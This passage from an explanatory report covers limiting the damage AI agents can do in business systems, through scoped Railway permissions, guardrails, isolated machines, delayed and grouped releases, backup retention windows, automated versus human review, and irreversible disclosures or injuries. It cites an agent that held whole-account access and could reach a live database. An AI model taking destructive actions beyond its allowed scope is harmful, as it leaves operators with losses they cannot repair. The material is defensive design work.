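Narrower permissions reduce ρ, the permanent damage that one decision can do, if they block the agent's most harmful actions. Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS's agent had access to the company's whole Railway account. Railway can also limit access to a single workspace, project or environment, and limiting the agent to the test environment would probably have kept it away from the live database.

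These levels mainly limit where an agent can act. An agent that must work on a live project may still be able to delete the project's data, so the company also needs to limit the kinds of action the agent can take. Railway's Guardrails feature lets an administrator forbid certain actions. When Abdelwahab described it in April 2026, it covered only two, both of which open a project to the internet.

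Another option is to give the agent a separate machine. Railway's *Changelog #0308* (2026) announces isolated machines for coding agents, with checkpoints and copies for trying several approaches at once. Customers can also connect these machines to their existing databases, but then the isolation no longer protects those databases, and restoring a checkpoint won't restore them.

#### Delaying and grouping changes

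Delaying publication gives people time to fix a mistake before anyone outside sees it. Suppose the shop's agent writes product descriptions, and the website publishes them at noon the next day. An editor who works from 9:00 to 11:00 can correct them before customers see them. The editor would miss a description finished at 11:30 if the website published it at noon the same day, so the shop needs a cut-off time. It also needs an exception for urgent warnings, such as a notice that a kettle can catch fire.

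The shop can also gather many small changes into one release, as Railway's dashboard does with staged changes. A customer can add a service, alter a setting and remove a database, but nothing happens until she has reviewed the whole set and pressed "deploy". She can discard one change and keep the others. Grouping moves the review to before the changes take effect, and it helps a reviewer notice mistakes that are visible only when the changes are seen together, such as the mix-up of pounds and kilograms.

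If the agent makes 40 changes a day, the shop now combines them into one daily release. On the counting view, damage that used to take 40 actions might now take one, so the label could change from diffuse to concentrated even though the shop became safer. On the repair view, the improvement depends on whether the reviewer examines the release. One deleted database is easy to miss among 39 harmless changes, so the summary should list deletions first. Because all 40 changes take effect together, a bad release can do more damage at once than any single change would have.

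### Changes that make failures harder to repair

A company can also turn a diffuse failure into a concentrated one, often while trying to save time or money. The shop's slow response time is 80 hours, and the voucher company's is 24.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The shop keeps deleted accounts for 3 days instead of 30 | 30 days to restore an account | 72 hours, less than the response time |
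| The shop approves refunds automatically instead of holding them for a person | A person checks each refund before the money leaves | The money leaves at midnight, up to 80 hours before anyone responds |
| The voucher company runs ten rate-limited agents instead of one | 30 hours until the loss is serious | 3 hours |

Shortening backup retention saves storage immediately, and staff won't notice the change until they need an old copy. Railway's *Backups* lets customers keep daily copies for six days, weekly copies for 27 and monthly copies for 89. These periods overstate how long a customer can safely take to notice a mistake. If the weekly copies are 26, 19, 12 and 5 days old, and an agent began corrupting data 20 days ago, only the oldest is clean, and it expires tomorrow. A customer can be sure of having a clean copy only if they notice the mistake within the retention period minus the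 gap between copies, which is about five days for the daily schedule, 20 for the weekly one and 59 for the monthly one.

A customer can use all three schedules together, and Railway charges only for the data unique to each copy. But wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and Railway tells customers to make separate database exports in case they lose the volume.

Automatic approval is harder to judge because the same setting can mean replacing the human reviewer with an automated check or removing review altogether. Anthropic's automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than its paid testers did, so replacing a tired person with a good check may make an agent safer. With no review, an agent could keep issuing wrong $40 refunds for three days, and the total loss may be serious even though a single wrong refund is trivial.

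Adding agents usually gives the same reviewers more work. If the backlog grows, the voucher company's response time will rise above 24 hours just as the time available falls to three hours. Running agents overnight or at weekends has a similar effect, because they make more decisions while nobody is there to read alerts.

A company that adds a new safeguard may also be tempted to weaken an old one. After adding a soft delete, the shop might stop reviewing deletions on the assumption that staff can always undo them, but staff can do so only if somebody still notices the mistake within the repair window. Before changing retention, approval, notices or the number of agents, a company should compare its response time with the new repair window, as it did when it first deployed the agent.

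### Damage that no redesign can undo

In October 2026 Railway disclosed that an unauthorised outsider might have seen customers' stored passwords and keys (Datta, 2026, *Railway's security incident*). Datta doesn't attribute the incident to an AI agent. Railway cancelled its own access keys and asked AI companies to cancel theirs. Creating a new password doesn't always disable the old one, so customers may have to disable it themselves to prevent further use. Disabling old credentials can prevent further misuse, but nothing can make information secret again once an outsider has read it. Some developers reported unexpected charges for AI services, though these are individual reports.

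A fast response to a disclosure still helps, because it can limit what people do with the information. In *CDN caching incident on 30 March, 2026* (2026), another Railway support thread, a customer complained that other users had seen its customers' data and that Railway hadn't notified it. A second customer also reported being affected and was still waiting for a response almost 48 hours later. A prompt warning would have let these customers warn the people concerned, but it couldn't have made the data private again. To prevent the disclosure, a company has to keep the data away from the system that might reveal it, or hold the output until somebody has checked it.

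Soft deletes can make disclosures worse. If an agent has saved customers' medical notes in the wrong folder, a system that keeps deleted files for 30 days will keep those notes for 30 days after they are deleted, and somebody may find them. The company should block access to the files at once, and may need a way to destroy them early. Early destruction cannot be undone, so a second person should approve it.

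Physical injury is even harder to reverse. If a warehouse agent drives a forklift into someone, the company can restore the agent's software and move the forklift back, but the person is still injured. A quick response can prevent a second injury and get medical help to the first person sooner. To prevent the first injury, the company can keep people out of the forklift's area or limit the forklift's speed. It can also make the forklift sound an alarm before entering an aisle, then wait long enough for the slowest person there to get out of the way.
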